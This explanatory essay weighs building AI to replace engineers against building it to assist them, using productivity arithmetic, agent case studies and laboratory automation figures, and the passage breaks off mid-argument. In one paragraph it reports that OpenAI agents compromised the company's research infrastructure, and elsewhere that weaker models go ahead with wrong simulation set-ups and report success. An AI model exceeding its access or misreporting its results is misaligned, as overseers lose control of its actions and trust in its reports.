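# Replacing or Assisting Engineers: How the Aim Behind AI Shapes the Systems Engineers Work With

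## What it means to automate or to augment an engineer

Artificial intelligence (AI) automates an engineer's work when it does some of the thinking in the engineer's place, and augments it when it leaves the thinking to the engineer and helps them do it better. Both aims are decades old. In a 1960 paper quoted by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly". The expert systems of the 1980s, an early kind of AI program, were instead meant to do the work of human specialists, but they never met expectations, as Fischer recounts in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*. The choice between the two aims matters more now because AI systems write software, redesign mechanical parts and improve computer chips. The engineers discussed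 here work in software and in mechanical, structural and aerospace design.

### The job as a bundle of tasks

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2026) write that "every job is a bundle of tasks." Their examples are a radiologist and a plumber, but the description also fits an engineer. An engineer designing a steel bracket to hold a pump sets the requirements (how heavy the pump is, how much it shakes, what the bracket may cost), proposes concepts (a casting, or welded plate), calculates the stresses and models the part in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The engineer then checks the design against the requirements and looks for anything they left out. Finally, a named person signs off and takes responsibility for the bracket. A software engineer's tasks are much the same, with code in place of steel. The tasks also loop, since a bad stress result sends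 the engineer back to the concepts.

For any single task, Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, offer a usable test: must the user still supply the expertise? An automatic gearbox passes as automation, since most new drivers never learn to use a clutch. A stethoscope does not, because it is no help to a layperson. The test gives three definitions:

- **Automation**: AI carries out a task so that the task no longer needs the human's expertise.
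- **Augmentation**: AI raises what a human achieves in a task that still needs the human's expertise.
- **Cognitive automation**: automation of thinking work, such as analysis, design and judgment, as opposed to manual work.

Engineers have used cognitive automation for a long time. Finite-element software divides a part, such as a bracket, into thousands of small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together, so it automates work that engineers would otherwise do by hand. The same software only augments the engineer in setting up the problem. Someone still has to decide where the bolts clamp the bracket and which loads to apply, and if those choices are wrong, the results will be wrong even when the software solves the equations precisely.

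The test is harder to apply when a person has to check the machine's work. Autor and Manyika hold that automation has not delivered what it promised if the operator's expertise must serve as the fail-safe. By that standard, an AI system that writes a whole stress report falls short if an engineer must then read it with an expert's eye. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that one can define tasks broadly or narrowly, and on a narrow definition the system has automated writing the report but not judging it. A claim that a product "automates structural analysis" therefore means little until the seller specifies which part of the analysis still needs an engineer.

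*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) draws the line elsewhere, sorting job tasks by how people converse with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Conversations count as automation when people hand over a task or feed results back until it works, and as augmentation when they refine a draft, learn something or have their own work checked. Each task is labelled according to which type has the larger share of conversations. A great strength of this method is that it uses real conversations, but a very small difference can decide the label. One task in the paper's table counts as augmentation with 48.23% of conversations against 47.87%. The method also measures something different from expertise. If an engineer types a one-line order and then spots an error in the answer from long experience, that would count as automation under this method but as augmentation under Autor and Manyika's test.

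### How automating a task can augment the job

The two definitions apply to tasks, and the effect on the job can be the opposite. If AI fully automates the stress calculation, for example, the engineer may become more productive and more valuable by spending the freed hours on concepts and requirements.

The effect of automation on workers depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson compare two groups of American office workers, though they give no such figures for engineers. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler work, such as filing and arithmetic, and left them the difficult reconciliations. The remaining job demanded more expertise, so fewer people qualified for it, and wages rose 39% while employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, software took over the complex work of tracking and pricing and left counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13% and their employment rose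 175%. In *Expertise*, the formal version of the argument, Autor and Thompson (2026) add that the same task may be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another, so automating it can replace experts in the first and augment them in the second. Their software example is basic coding, which may be inexpert work for a senior engineer but the work a junior developer is paid to do.

To illustrate the effect on output, suppose the bracket, with its drawings and paperwork, takes 100 hours. AI takes over the 40 hours of calculating and modelling, and checking its work takes 10 hours. The split between tasks is invented, but the method works for any split.

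| Task | Hours before | Hours with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting requirements | 10 | 10 |
| Proposing concepts | 15 | 15 |
| Calculating | 20 | 0 |
| Modelling | 20 | 0 |
| Checking | 25 | 35 |
| Signing off | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The same work now takes 70% of the time, so output per engineer rises by a factor of 100/70, or about 1.43. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the original hours and checking its work adds back a share *c*, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a* + *c*). Even if checking took no time, the factor would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because the other 60 hours of work remain. If checking took as long as the work it replaced, output would not rise. Checking also grows from a quarter of the engineer's time to half.

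The sum assumes that the AI's work is good enough to keep. If a fraction *f* of it fails the check and the engineer redoes that part by hand, the total becomes 70 + 40*f* hours. If a quarter of the work fails, the job takes 80 hours and the factor drops to 1.25. If three quarters fail, the job takes 100 hours and the AI saves no time.

The number of engineers the firm employs also depends on how many more brackets the market wants. If each engineer produces 1.43 times as many designs, ten engineers can do what fourteen used to, or seven can do what ten used to, and the team keeps its size only if the firm wants about 43% more designs. An AI system can therefore augment every engineer who uses it and still leave fewer of them in work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economic research, describes two competing effects of automation, which displaces workers from tasks but also raises output.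 Acemoglu and colleagues observe that even a tool that only makes workers faster at what they already do can lower their earnings, if the price of the work falls faster than output rises.

### Two meanings of "framing"

Arguments about AI and engineers often depend on how people "frame" a system. Replacement framing means building or describing an AI system as something that does the engineer's job, while augmentation framing means building or describing it as something that helps the engineer do the job. People can build a system to do the job but describe it as helping the engineer, or the reverse.

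Fischer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, contrasts "AI versus Humans", research that aims to replace people, with "AI and Humans", research that aims to empower them. The aim shapes what builders try to get working. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it aims to build an automated AI researcher.

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics to show how much a tool's aim can change its design. Mechanics are not engineers, but the comparison is unusually clear. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses a camera on the worker's hard hat and gives instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow. The AMT Assistant takes a trained technician's photographs, data and notes, asks further questions, and recommends tests and procedures. A third tool, AMT Liftoff, helps technicians learn to maintain spacecraft,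 which few people yet have the skills to do. The first two could be used on the same aircraft, but by the test of expertise, the first automates the mechanic's diagnosis and the second augments it.

Whether a system is described as assisting or replacing engineers depends on its label, and the label engineers hear at work is usually the one their employer chooses. A manager could introduce the same program as "your new assistant" or "our first digital engineer" without anyone changing its code. Vendors also choose labels. In June 2026 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, announced a "fully autonomous virtual engineer", according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). The same article says the new capabilities let customers run dynamic simulations in automated workflows, which is part of an engineer's work, but the label covers the whole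 job.

A system's label may not match the aim behind it, and how an engineer uses the system can override both. Autor and Manyika argue that in any one task AI will either automate or collaborate, depending on how people design it and how someone chooses to use it. An engineer can use a system built to replace engineers as a source of first drafts or, when tired, accept an assistant's answers without question.

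### What AI agents do in engineering work now

These systems are increasingly AI agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks without a prompt at each step. A mechanical example from November 2026 shows how much of an engineer's bundle of tasks an agent can take on. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. When the stent expands, strain concentrates in the bends of its struts. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD geometry and run 15 simulations of about two hours each. It proposed designs, predicted their results, wrote its own code to analyse each simulation and revised the shape, with no human intervention during the session. It lowered the target measure of strain by 32%, for US$19 of model use. With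 the same number of simulations, Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, improved the original design by a tenth and then stopped improving it.

Of the six tasks, the agent did the concepts, the modelling and much of the analysis. People handled the beginning and the end. They chose what to minimise and what limits the stent had to meet, defined the geometry the agent could change, and wrote the simulation set-up, because weaker models go ahead with a wrong set-up and report success. They also had an earlier design by the agent tested in a more detailed simulation of the full deployment, which the agent never saw. That simulation showed 14% less strain than in the original design, compared with 25% less by the agent's own measure.

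Other branches of engineering look similar. In chip design, OpenAI's models helped AMD improve a forthcoming graphics processor by up to 14% on combined power, performance and area, according to Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. Results are less consistent when the request is vague. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tested agents on turning such requests into working mechanisms across 46 families, from clamps to coin sorters, and found that skill at 3D modelling does not guarantee a working mechanism. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), a library of instructions for such agents, emphasizes checks because a wrong number can break a part.

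In software, OpenAI estimates how often its own agents finish research tasks with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The estimates also differ widely by kind of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

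In the bracket sum, a 79% rate cuts the hours to about 78 and raises output per engineer by a factor of 1.28, while a 25% rate leaves the hours at exactly 100, so the engineer saves no time. This estimate is crude and probably too harsh on the agents, because it treats a task that needed one human intervention as a task to redo from scratch. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Still, within one company and one month, the same agents could be close to automating one task and of doubtful help with another.

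### Three views and four questions

People draw three different conclusions from this evidence about what to build. Some would build AI to do the engineer's work outright, because engineering expertise is scarce and slow to develop, and a system that needs an engineer at every step is still limited by that scarcity. Others would build AI to assist engineers, because engineering still depends on human judgment and, as Autor and Manyika argue, a collaborative tool can be useful without being nearly flawless. Still others reject the choice, because one system can automate some tasks and augment others, and the boundary between the two moves as AI improves.

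They part on four questions.

1. Does the aim of the builders change what gets built, or would technology and the market lead to much the same systems anyway?
2. Do engineers working with AI do better than engineers alone and better than AI alone, a result that researchers call complementarity?
3. Do engineers lose their skills, or never acquire them, when AI does the work that used to train them?
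4. Who answers for a design when AI has done much of the thinking and a person signs the drawing?

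## The case for building AI to replace engineers

The AI laboratories are openly trying to automate their own engineers first. In September 2026 OpenAI gave March 2028 as the target for its automated AI researcher, a system meant to "work under human supervision". It also said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

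According to the newsletter Turing Post, The Information reported on a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff to "turn our models into primary developers", with AI that can improve itself as the end goal. An earlier memo had focused on human coders, pushing the team behind Gemini, Google's AI model, to become "the most efficient coders and AI scientists in the world" by using Google's own AI.

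Some companies exist to build AI that replaces engineers. Mechanize, a start-up launched in 2025 to make simulated workplaces and tests for AI agents, described its goal as "the full automation of the economy". In physical engineering, *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes industry leaders who hope to build "general-purpose AI engineers" that would not be limited by the boundaries between disciplines, as human engineers are.

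In its version of replacement, OpenAI wants to automate the work between setting research priorities and judging results. Its staff still set those priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

### Four arguments for replacement

Engineering expertise is scarce, slow to acquire and uneven. In the United States an engineering licence usually takes a four-year degree and about four years of supervised work, and even then one licensed engineer may design a good bracket for a pump and another a poor one. An assistant does little about the shortage, because it is only useful to someone who already has an engineer. A town that cannot afford to have a structural engineer inspect its footbridge gains nothing from software that makes structural engineers faster, except perhaps a lower fee. OpenAI argues more generally that automated research can "bring down the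 cost of advanced intelligence". However, the town cannot tell whether an AI's assessment of the bridge is right.

A trained model can also run in as many copies as the available computers allow, while training an engineer produces only one engineer. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once in October, and that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

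Copies of an AI engineer still cost money to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, at list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day and the heaviest users $23,000. The median comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. Ten engineers will also probably make different errors, but ten copies of one model are likely to share a blind spot, which would put the same flaw in every design.

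Keeping a person in the loop also slows the work down. The stent agent's 15 two-hour simulations take 30 hours when run one after another, so an agent that starts at nine on Monday morning finishes at three on Tuesday afternoon. If an engineer working nine to five had to approve each design before its simulation could start, only five simulations could start each day, the last at five o'clock, even if the engineer answered instantly. The work would then take 58 hours, ending at seven on Wednesday evening.

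OpenAI expects something similar in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become "the important bottlenecks to future progress". If the remaining human step always sets the pace, the argument about speed is always a reason to automate that step next, even when that step is an approval that OpenAI now reserves for people.

The most contested argument is that once AI is good enough, engineers who edit its work will make that work worse. Human changes help only while they fix more errors than they introduce, and a better AI leaves fewer errors to fix. OpenAI's figures don't suggest that long research tasks have reached that point. People stepped in on most of the longer tasks its agents completed, though the count does not separate interventions that rescued a task from ones that merely interrupted it. In interviews, OpenAI's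 researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

OpenAI also wants to automate AI research because an automated researcher can do safety research, which might help people keep control of AI. But OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that builds its own successors, and it ran into one of the problems over the summer. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two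 weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Having an engineer read an agent's work as it goes along is slow, but the engineer may notice when the agent does something nobody asked for.

### How far AI gets without an engineer

OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, double the rate in March, is the most direct public measure of AI working alone. But the mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI notes, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. For example, if researchers delegated only the monitoring of training runs (79% success) and the coding for serving models (25%), in equal numbers, the overall rate would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved.

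The estimate also covers only the tasks that researchers gave to an agent, presumably ones they thought it might manage. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. So 46% is not the share of a researcher's job that AI can do. The rise over seven months is still large, and it appears in the longer tasks too.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more cautious. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and some automation of its components in which "humans remain involved". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

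The 88% and the 46% can both be true, because Google counted code changes and OpenAI counted delegated tasks. A person who corrects an agent once mid-task has contributed to the change, even if the agent typed every line. Google's figure therefore illustrates the difference between AI writing the code and AI doing the engineer's job.

A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, usually understood as AI building better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. But as the newspaper explains the term, it involves AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is augmentation.

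Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August its model Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude also did the rating, which is a reason to treat the 26% as approximate.

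METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the group had found most informative.

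*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) found observers split between those who expect full automation and those who see a mundane extension of existing software. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to call mundane, even though Claude was the judge. But people still direct the work at all of these companies.

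### AI alone on physical design

Results for physical engineering are fewer and go out of date quickly. Guo and colleagues collected 101 design problems in nine fields, including mechanical systems, structures and robotics. Each problem came with a reference design, which proved a solution existed, and a program that tested answers against the required performance, often by simulation. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models they tried in 2025, passing 34% of the time. The best score was 29% on mechanical problems and 50% on structural ones, and no model passed any trial on analog circuits.

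Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a baseline for 2025 and don't show what AI can do now. The scores were also imprecise at the time, because with seven mechanical problems and three trials of each, one lucky trial moves the score by almost five points. Each trial in the main test allowed only one submission, whereas the stent agent could revise its design after every simulation.

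Research on CAD shows more precisely where AI working alone goes wrong. In *LLM4CAD-Editor*, Sun and Sha (2026) trained a mid-sized open model to edit parts from three kinds of written instruction: change a stated number, carry out a named operation such as rounding an edge, or meet a goal such as "make this part stronger". They measured the overlap between the edited part and the intended one as the volume the two share divided by the volume they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. They also measured how far the edited CAD program was from the intended one.

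| Instruction | Overlap with the intended part | Average distance from the intended program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a stated number | 0.935 | 0.176 |
| Carry out a named operation | 0.871 | 0.579 |
| Meet a stated goal | 0.708 | 2.859 |

The model did worse as the instruction left more of the engineering to it. Some of the drop comes from the test, because there are many ways to make a part stronger, and a good edit scores badly if it differs from the stored answer. On a separate measure that used an AI system to help judge the results, 82% of the edits made to meet a stated goal satisfied the intent.

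The high scores also need careful interpretation, because a plate with a bolt hole two millimetres out of place overlaps almost perfectly with the correct plate, yet the bolt does not fit. Sun and Sha themselves write that AI-generated CAD models often lack geometric precision, which has kept such systems closer to sources of concepts than to reliable design tools.

### Why cheap checking matters so much

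Replacement works best when a computer can check the result automatically and cheaply. Suppose an agent gets a certain task right one time in four. If a program can tell right answers from wrong ones for a few cents, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. With independent attempts, it needs four on average and has a 94% chance of succeeding within ten (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If an engineer has to spend an hour checking each attempt instead, each success takes four hours of the engineer's time on average, which is longer than the engineer would need to do a three-hour task alone.

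More generally, if an attempt costs *g*, a check costs *k* and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is (*g* + *k*)/*p*. Automation saves money when that is less than the cost of having an engineer do the task. If attempts and checks are both cheap, *p* can be low, so an unreliable agent can replace an engineer at some tasks, while a much more reliable one would cost more than an engineer at others.

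This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that misreads the task once may misread it ten times. It also assumes that the check is accurate. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one bad attempt in twenty. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 250 good ones pass along with about 38 of the 750 bad ones, so 13% of the accepted work is wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a web page but not for a bracket that holds up a pump.

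Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can check their work almost perfectly. Games ship as machine code, which people can hardly read, so the hobbyists write readable source code that should compile into the same program, and a computer compares the result with the original. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explained that this check is why the work suits AI agents. By October 2026, hobbyists using AI were doing work that used to take volunteer teams years. On October 15, decomp.dev, a hub for the hobby, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026).

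Ordinary software can have a similar check if somebody has already written the tests. Emil Stenström built JustHTML, a program that reads the code of web pages, by having coding agents work against an existing set of tests for such programs. The developer Simon Willison then translated it into another programming language in four and a half hours with GPT-5.2, a model that is now a year old. In both cases the agents could work fast because other people had already specified in detail what counted as a correct result.

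Without such a check, the work of validating results piles up. In October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results, including computer-verifiable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science policy.

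### Which engineering work meets the condition

Rewriting, porting and speeding up existing software come closest, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Even there, a good check does not guarantee success. Engineers can time the code that serves a model and compare its output with a slower version's, so the work seems checkable, yet agents managed only 25% of it. Every model also failed on the analog circuits in 2025, although a simulator could test them. A check helps only if the agent sometimes finds a good answer.

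Chip design meets much of the condition, since software can calculate a circuit's power, performance and area before anyone makes it. Shape optimisation meets it in part. A stent simulation takes two hours rather than seconds, but it runs without an engineer. However, the check is less accurate. A more detailed simulation of the earlier stent design showed little more than half the improvement that the agent had measured. An agent that searches for designs with lower simulated strain will also find some that reduce the simulated strain more than the real strain.

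In the bracket example, a program can easily check at least whether the equations in the stress calculation balance and the dimensions in the CAD model match. The calculation and the model together took 40 of the 100 hours. No program can check whether the engineer wrote down the right requirements, or whether the pump will shake harder than its supplier promised. A simulation can estimate whether the bracket will crack after ten winters outdoors, but a full check takes ten winters.

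Advocates of replacement can answer that people can build checks. Mechanize is attempting to do so for one job after another with simulated workplaces that include tests, and a firm that invests in good simulators will be able to hand over more of its design work to AI. This is a strong reply for products that a company designs repeatedly, such as brackets, gears or chip blocks, because it can spread the cost of the check over thousands of designs. It is much weaker for a one-off bridge, where writing a check that covers everything the bridge must withstand may take as much engineering as designing the bridge.

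## The case for building AI to assist engineers

Since the 1960s, some researchers have argued that on projects like a one-off bridge, computers should make the engineer better at the job. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, set out the first full programme of this kind. Engelbart wanted to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had looked insoluble.

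Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary architect who designs a building for a steep hillside on a screen three feet across. A computer, which he called the architect's "clerk", draws the site, shows the excavation from any angle and looks up catalogue data. The architect knows buildings well enough to ask whether sun on the windows could blind drivers on the road above. The computer does the geometry and calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

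Engelbart wanted to improve the combination of a trained person and their tools, language and methods of working. He doubted that human intelligence limited this combination, so he expected better tools and methods to keep raising what people achieved. He proposed starting with computer programming and using each gain in effectiveness to produce the next. OpenAI now hopes for similar compounding from automating its own research, whereas Engelbart expected the gains to compound through people.

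Engelbart and today's advocates of replacement disagree on the claim about intelligence. If a model has better judgment than the engineer, a better screen for the engineer won't help much. Engelbart could not test this, because no program in 1962 could have designed the building alone.

### Engineers discover the problem while solving it

Engineers rarely start with a complete problem. Suppose the engineer designing the pump bracket makes it stiffer so that it shakes less, and finds that the thicker arm blocks the bolts a mechanic has to reach. Nobody had listed access to the bolts as a requirement. The engineer phones the plant, learns that the pump could stand ten centimetres further out, and has a different bracket to design. Software that returns the best bracket for a fixed specification would have met the original requirements with a bracket the plant could not use.

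In March 1992 the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* published two papers that drew conclusions for AI from this feature of design. Gerhard Fischer and Kumiyo Nakakoji urged researchers in their subtitle to empower human designers, not replace them, and Fischer's group built critic systems, programs that comment on a designer's work instead of producing the design. Schön (1992), in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation*, distinguished the goal of assisting designers from that of matching their output by whatever method works, and from that of reproducing how people design, which he thought a formidable task for a computer.

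One of Schön's cases is Petra, an architecture student designing a school. She drew six classrooms, judged them too small to do much with, and regrouped them into three L shapes. Looking at the new drawing, she noticed two benefits she had not intended when she made the change. Each L put neighbouring grades together, which she wanted for educational reasons, and the layout created usable outdoor space.

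The same thing happened with a construction kit made for engineering students. A student called Rex built a three-dimensional cross and wanted to connect its six ends, but found no rigid piece of the right size. He used the kit's flexible tubes instead, which another student had used as rigid beams. When those were also the wrong length, he worked out how to join short ones to long ones. The problem arose only after he had built the cross, so nobody could have put it in a specification.

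Schön concluded that designers construct the space of possible solutions as well as search it. He thought that a program could match designers' output only where that space stays fixed, for example in a narrow part of the design process. He considered a design assistant "by far the most promising" purpose for AI in design. His evidence, mostly from architects and students, shows how people design but does not prove that a machine must design the same way. His exception for narrow, fixed problems fits the stent agent, since people had set its goal and its limits. But the part of design that people can fix in advance and hand over has turned out to be large.

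Fischer (2026), in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, uses the term "problem framing" for deciding what the problem is, and gives an example from aerospace. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors with locks that only people inside could control. On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as designed. Its designers had framed the problem as keeping intruders out, but the real need was to keep the aircraft under safe control whoever was in the cockpit.

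Human experts chose the narrow frame in this example, so it favours people over AI less clearly than it may seem to. Fischer suggests that a current language model, drawing on accident records and psychiatric research, might have pointed out the danger from inside, though he also asks whether such stories depend on hindsight. He cites a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues that found language models did not reliably improve problem framing. The models gave experienced designers new ways of seeing the problem but did not help inexperienced ones. He concludes that the models are for now "predominantly downstream tools", good at working within a frame that somebody else has set.

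AI agents have weakened part of this argument. An agent that simulates a design, studies the result and revises the shape is doing something close to what Petra did, and it could in principle report that the specification looks wrong. The part about authority holds up better. The plant's owner decides whether to move the pump or pay for a more expensive bracket, and even a more intelligent model still has to ask. Someone has to discuss the choice with the owner, but it doesn't have to be an engineer, and an owner might one day prefer to discuss it with the AI.

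### Keeping the engineer in control

In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman bases his case on human control. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that know a user's interests and act on their own initiative, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and direct. He argues that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because they, not the machines, are responsible for the outcome.

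Shneiderman therefore favours interfaces that show objects and possible actions on the screen, so that a person chooses each action and sees its effect. CAD software already works much like this when an engineer drags the face of a part and watches the part change. Shneiderman also wants systems to log their activity, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that people can investigate failures and near misses.

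Agents are hard to fit into this scheme. An engineer who approves every step, as in the stent example, loses much of the agent's speed. A log lets the engineer find out later what the agent tried, which is useful for an investigation but doesn't give the engineer control while the agent is working.

Shneiderman's claim in the same essay that computers with machine learning repeat the past is now dated and hard to reconcile with an agent that improved a stent further than an industrial optimiser could. His point about responsibility does not depend on any weakness in AI, so it would apply equally to a model that made fewer mistakes than any engineer.

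He also disagrees with other supporters of assistive AI about what an assistant should be. He expects the future to belong to "supertools" rather than teammates, partners or collaborators. Autor and Manyika want a collaborator, and their model is two clinicians who disagree about a patient, talk it through and perhaps reach a diagnosis neither had considered. An engineer could only operate a supertool, but could argue with a collaborator about whether a weld will crack.

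### Why an assistant can afford more mistakes

Autor and Manyika argue that an automation tool must be nearly flawless almost all the time because nobody supervises it. Nobody would tolerate a gearbox that sometimes failed to change gear, for example. A collaboration tool can be useful even if it is much less reliable, because the user brings the expertise. They add that a machine that tries to automate a task and fails also makes a bad collaborator. It is designed to deliver answers rather than discuss them, so an expert who doubts an answer can only accept it or override it. They cite radiologists whose diagnoses did not improve with a good AI tool, and an airliner whose autopilot abruptly returned control to startled pilots.

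To estimate roughly how much difference a supervising engineer makes, suppose a correct answer from the AI saves two hours and a wrong answer that the engineer catches wastes half an hour. A wrong answer that nobody catches leads to 40 hours of rework or, in a more serious case, a loss equivalent to 4,000 hours. The table gives the share of answers that must be correct for the AI to break even.

| Cost of a missed error | Nobody checks | Engineer catches nine errors in ten |
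| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours | 95.2% | 69.0% |
| 4,000 hours | 99.95% | 99.5% |

A correct answer saves *s* hours, a caught error wastes *w* hours and a missed error wastes *L* hours. If the engineer catches a share *d* of the errors, an average error wastes *E* = *dw* + (1 − *d*)*L* hours. The AI breaks even when its accuracy is *E*/(*s* + *E*). The calculation leaves out the time the engineer spends checking answers, which would raise the figures in the right-hand column.

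For ordinary work, the table supports Autor and Manyika. An AI that is right three times in four would be far too unreliable to use on its own but worth having with an engineer who catches most of its errors. But when a missed error does great damage, even the assistant must be right 99.5% of the time. Accuracy also matters for the laser level, one of their examples of a collaboration tool. It helps a builder make a house frame square because it is almost always accurate, and if it were wrong one time in ten, the builder might well not notice.

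An assistant's errors need to be easy to catch, which is why failed automation makes a poor collaborator. An engineer can't check a program that returns only the word "safe", but if the program also lists the loads it assumed, the engineer can see that it forgot the weight of the water in the pipes. If the engineer stops reading the list, nobody is checking the program's work, even if the product is called an assistant. Fischer acknowledges such over-reliance as a pitfall of the approach he prefers, along with the loss of skills and the effort it takes to learn powerful tools.

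Advocates of replacement can also use the table to support their case. An automatic test that catches nine errors in ten does the job of the engineer in the right-hand column, so an agent with such a test could reach 69% on its own. They can also object that "nearly flawless" is the wrong standard. Autor and Manyika themselves say that automation need not outperform people, citing self-checkout lines, and that even the best experts are fallible and inconsistent. If engineers miss a load case in 2% of designs and an AI misses one in 1%, the AI is the safer choice even though it is far from flawless, provided that its errors are no more serious.

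They have a stronger case against automating a whole job when a machine can do only some of its tasks. In 1984 General Motors opened a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, that was supposed to run on robots with few workers. The robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed the plant in 1992. The robots were doing manual work, but an engineering firm could make the same mistake by laying off its checkers before it knows which errors its software makes.

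### The Turing trap

In a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them, so workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. The trap is that people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and with it the means to change course. When AI augments people, they remain necessary to the work and can insist on a share of what the work produces.

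As a simplified example, suppose an engineer using AI produces designs worth $400,000 a year for a firm. If the AI produces nothing of value without an engineer, the firm would lose the whole $400,000 without one, so it would pay an engineer up to that amount. If the AI alone could produce designs worth $350,000, the firm would lose only $50,000 and would pay an engineer no more than that, even though the engineer and the AI together still produce $400,000. The actual salary also depends on how many other engineers could take the job.

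But augmentation doesn't guarantee engineers bargaining power. If a firm needs fewer engineers because each works faster, those competing for the remaining jobs are in a weak position, even if each is indispensable to the design. The trap is also an argument about who gains, not whether the bridge is better. The town that cannot afford an engineer would benefit from an AI that could reliably inspect its footbridge, and it has little reason to give that up to protect engineers' salaries. It might reasonably worry about depending on the one company that sells the AI.

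### What AI's progress has done to the argument

The economic argument depends on how soon AI can fully automate work. In August 2025, Autor and Manyika forecast that AI would probably not be ready for full automation, in a meaningful sense, for most of the next decade. They argued that imperfect automation is no more a first step towards full automation than jumping halfway across a canyon is a first step towards jumping all the way.

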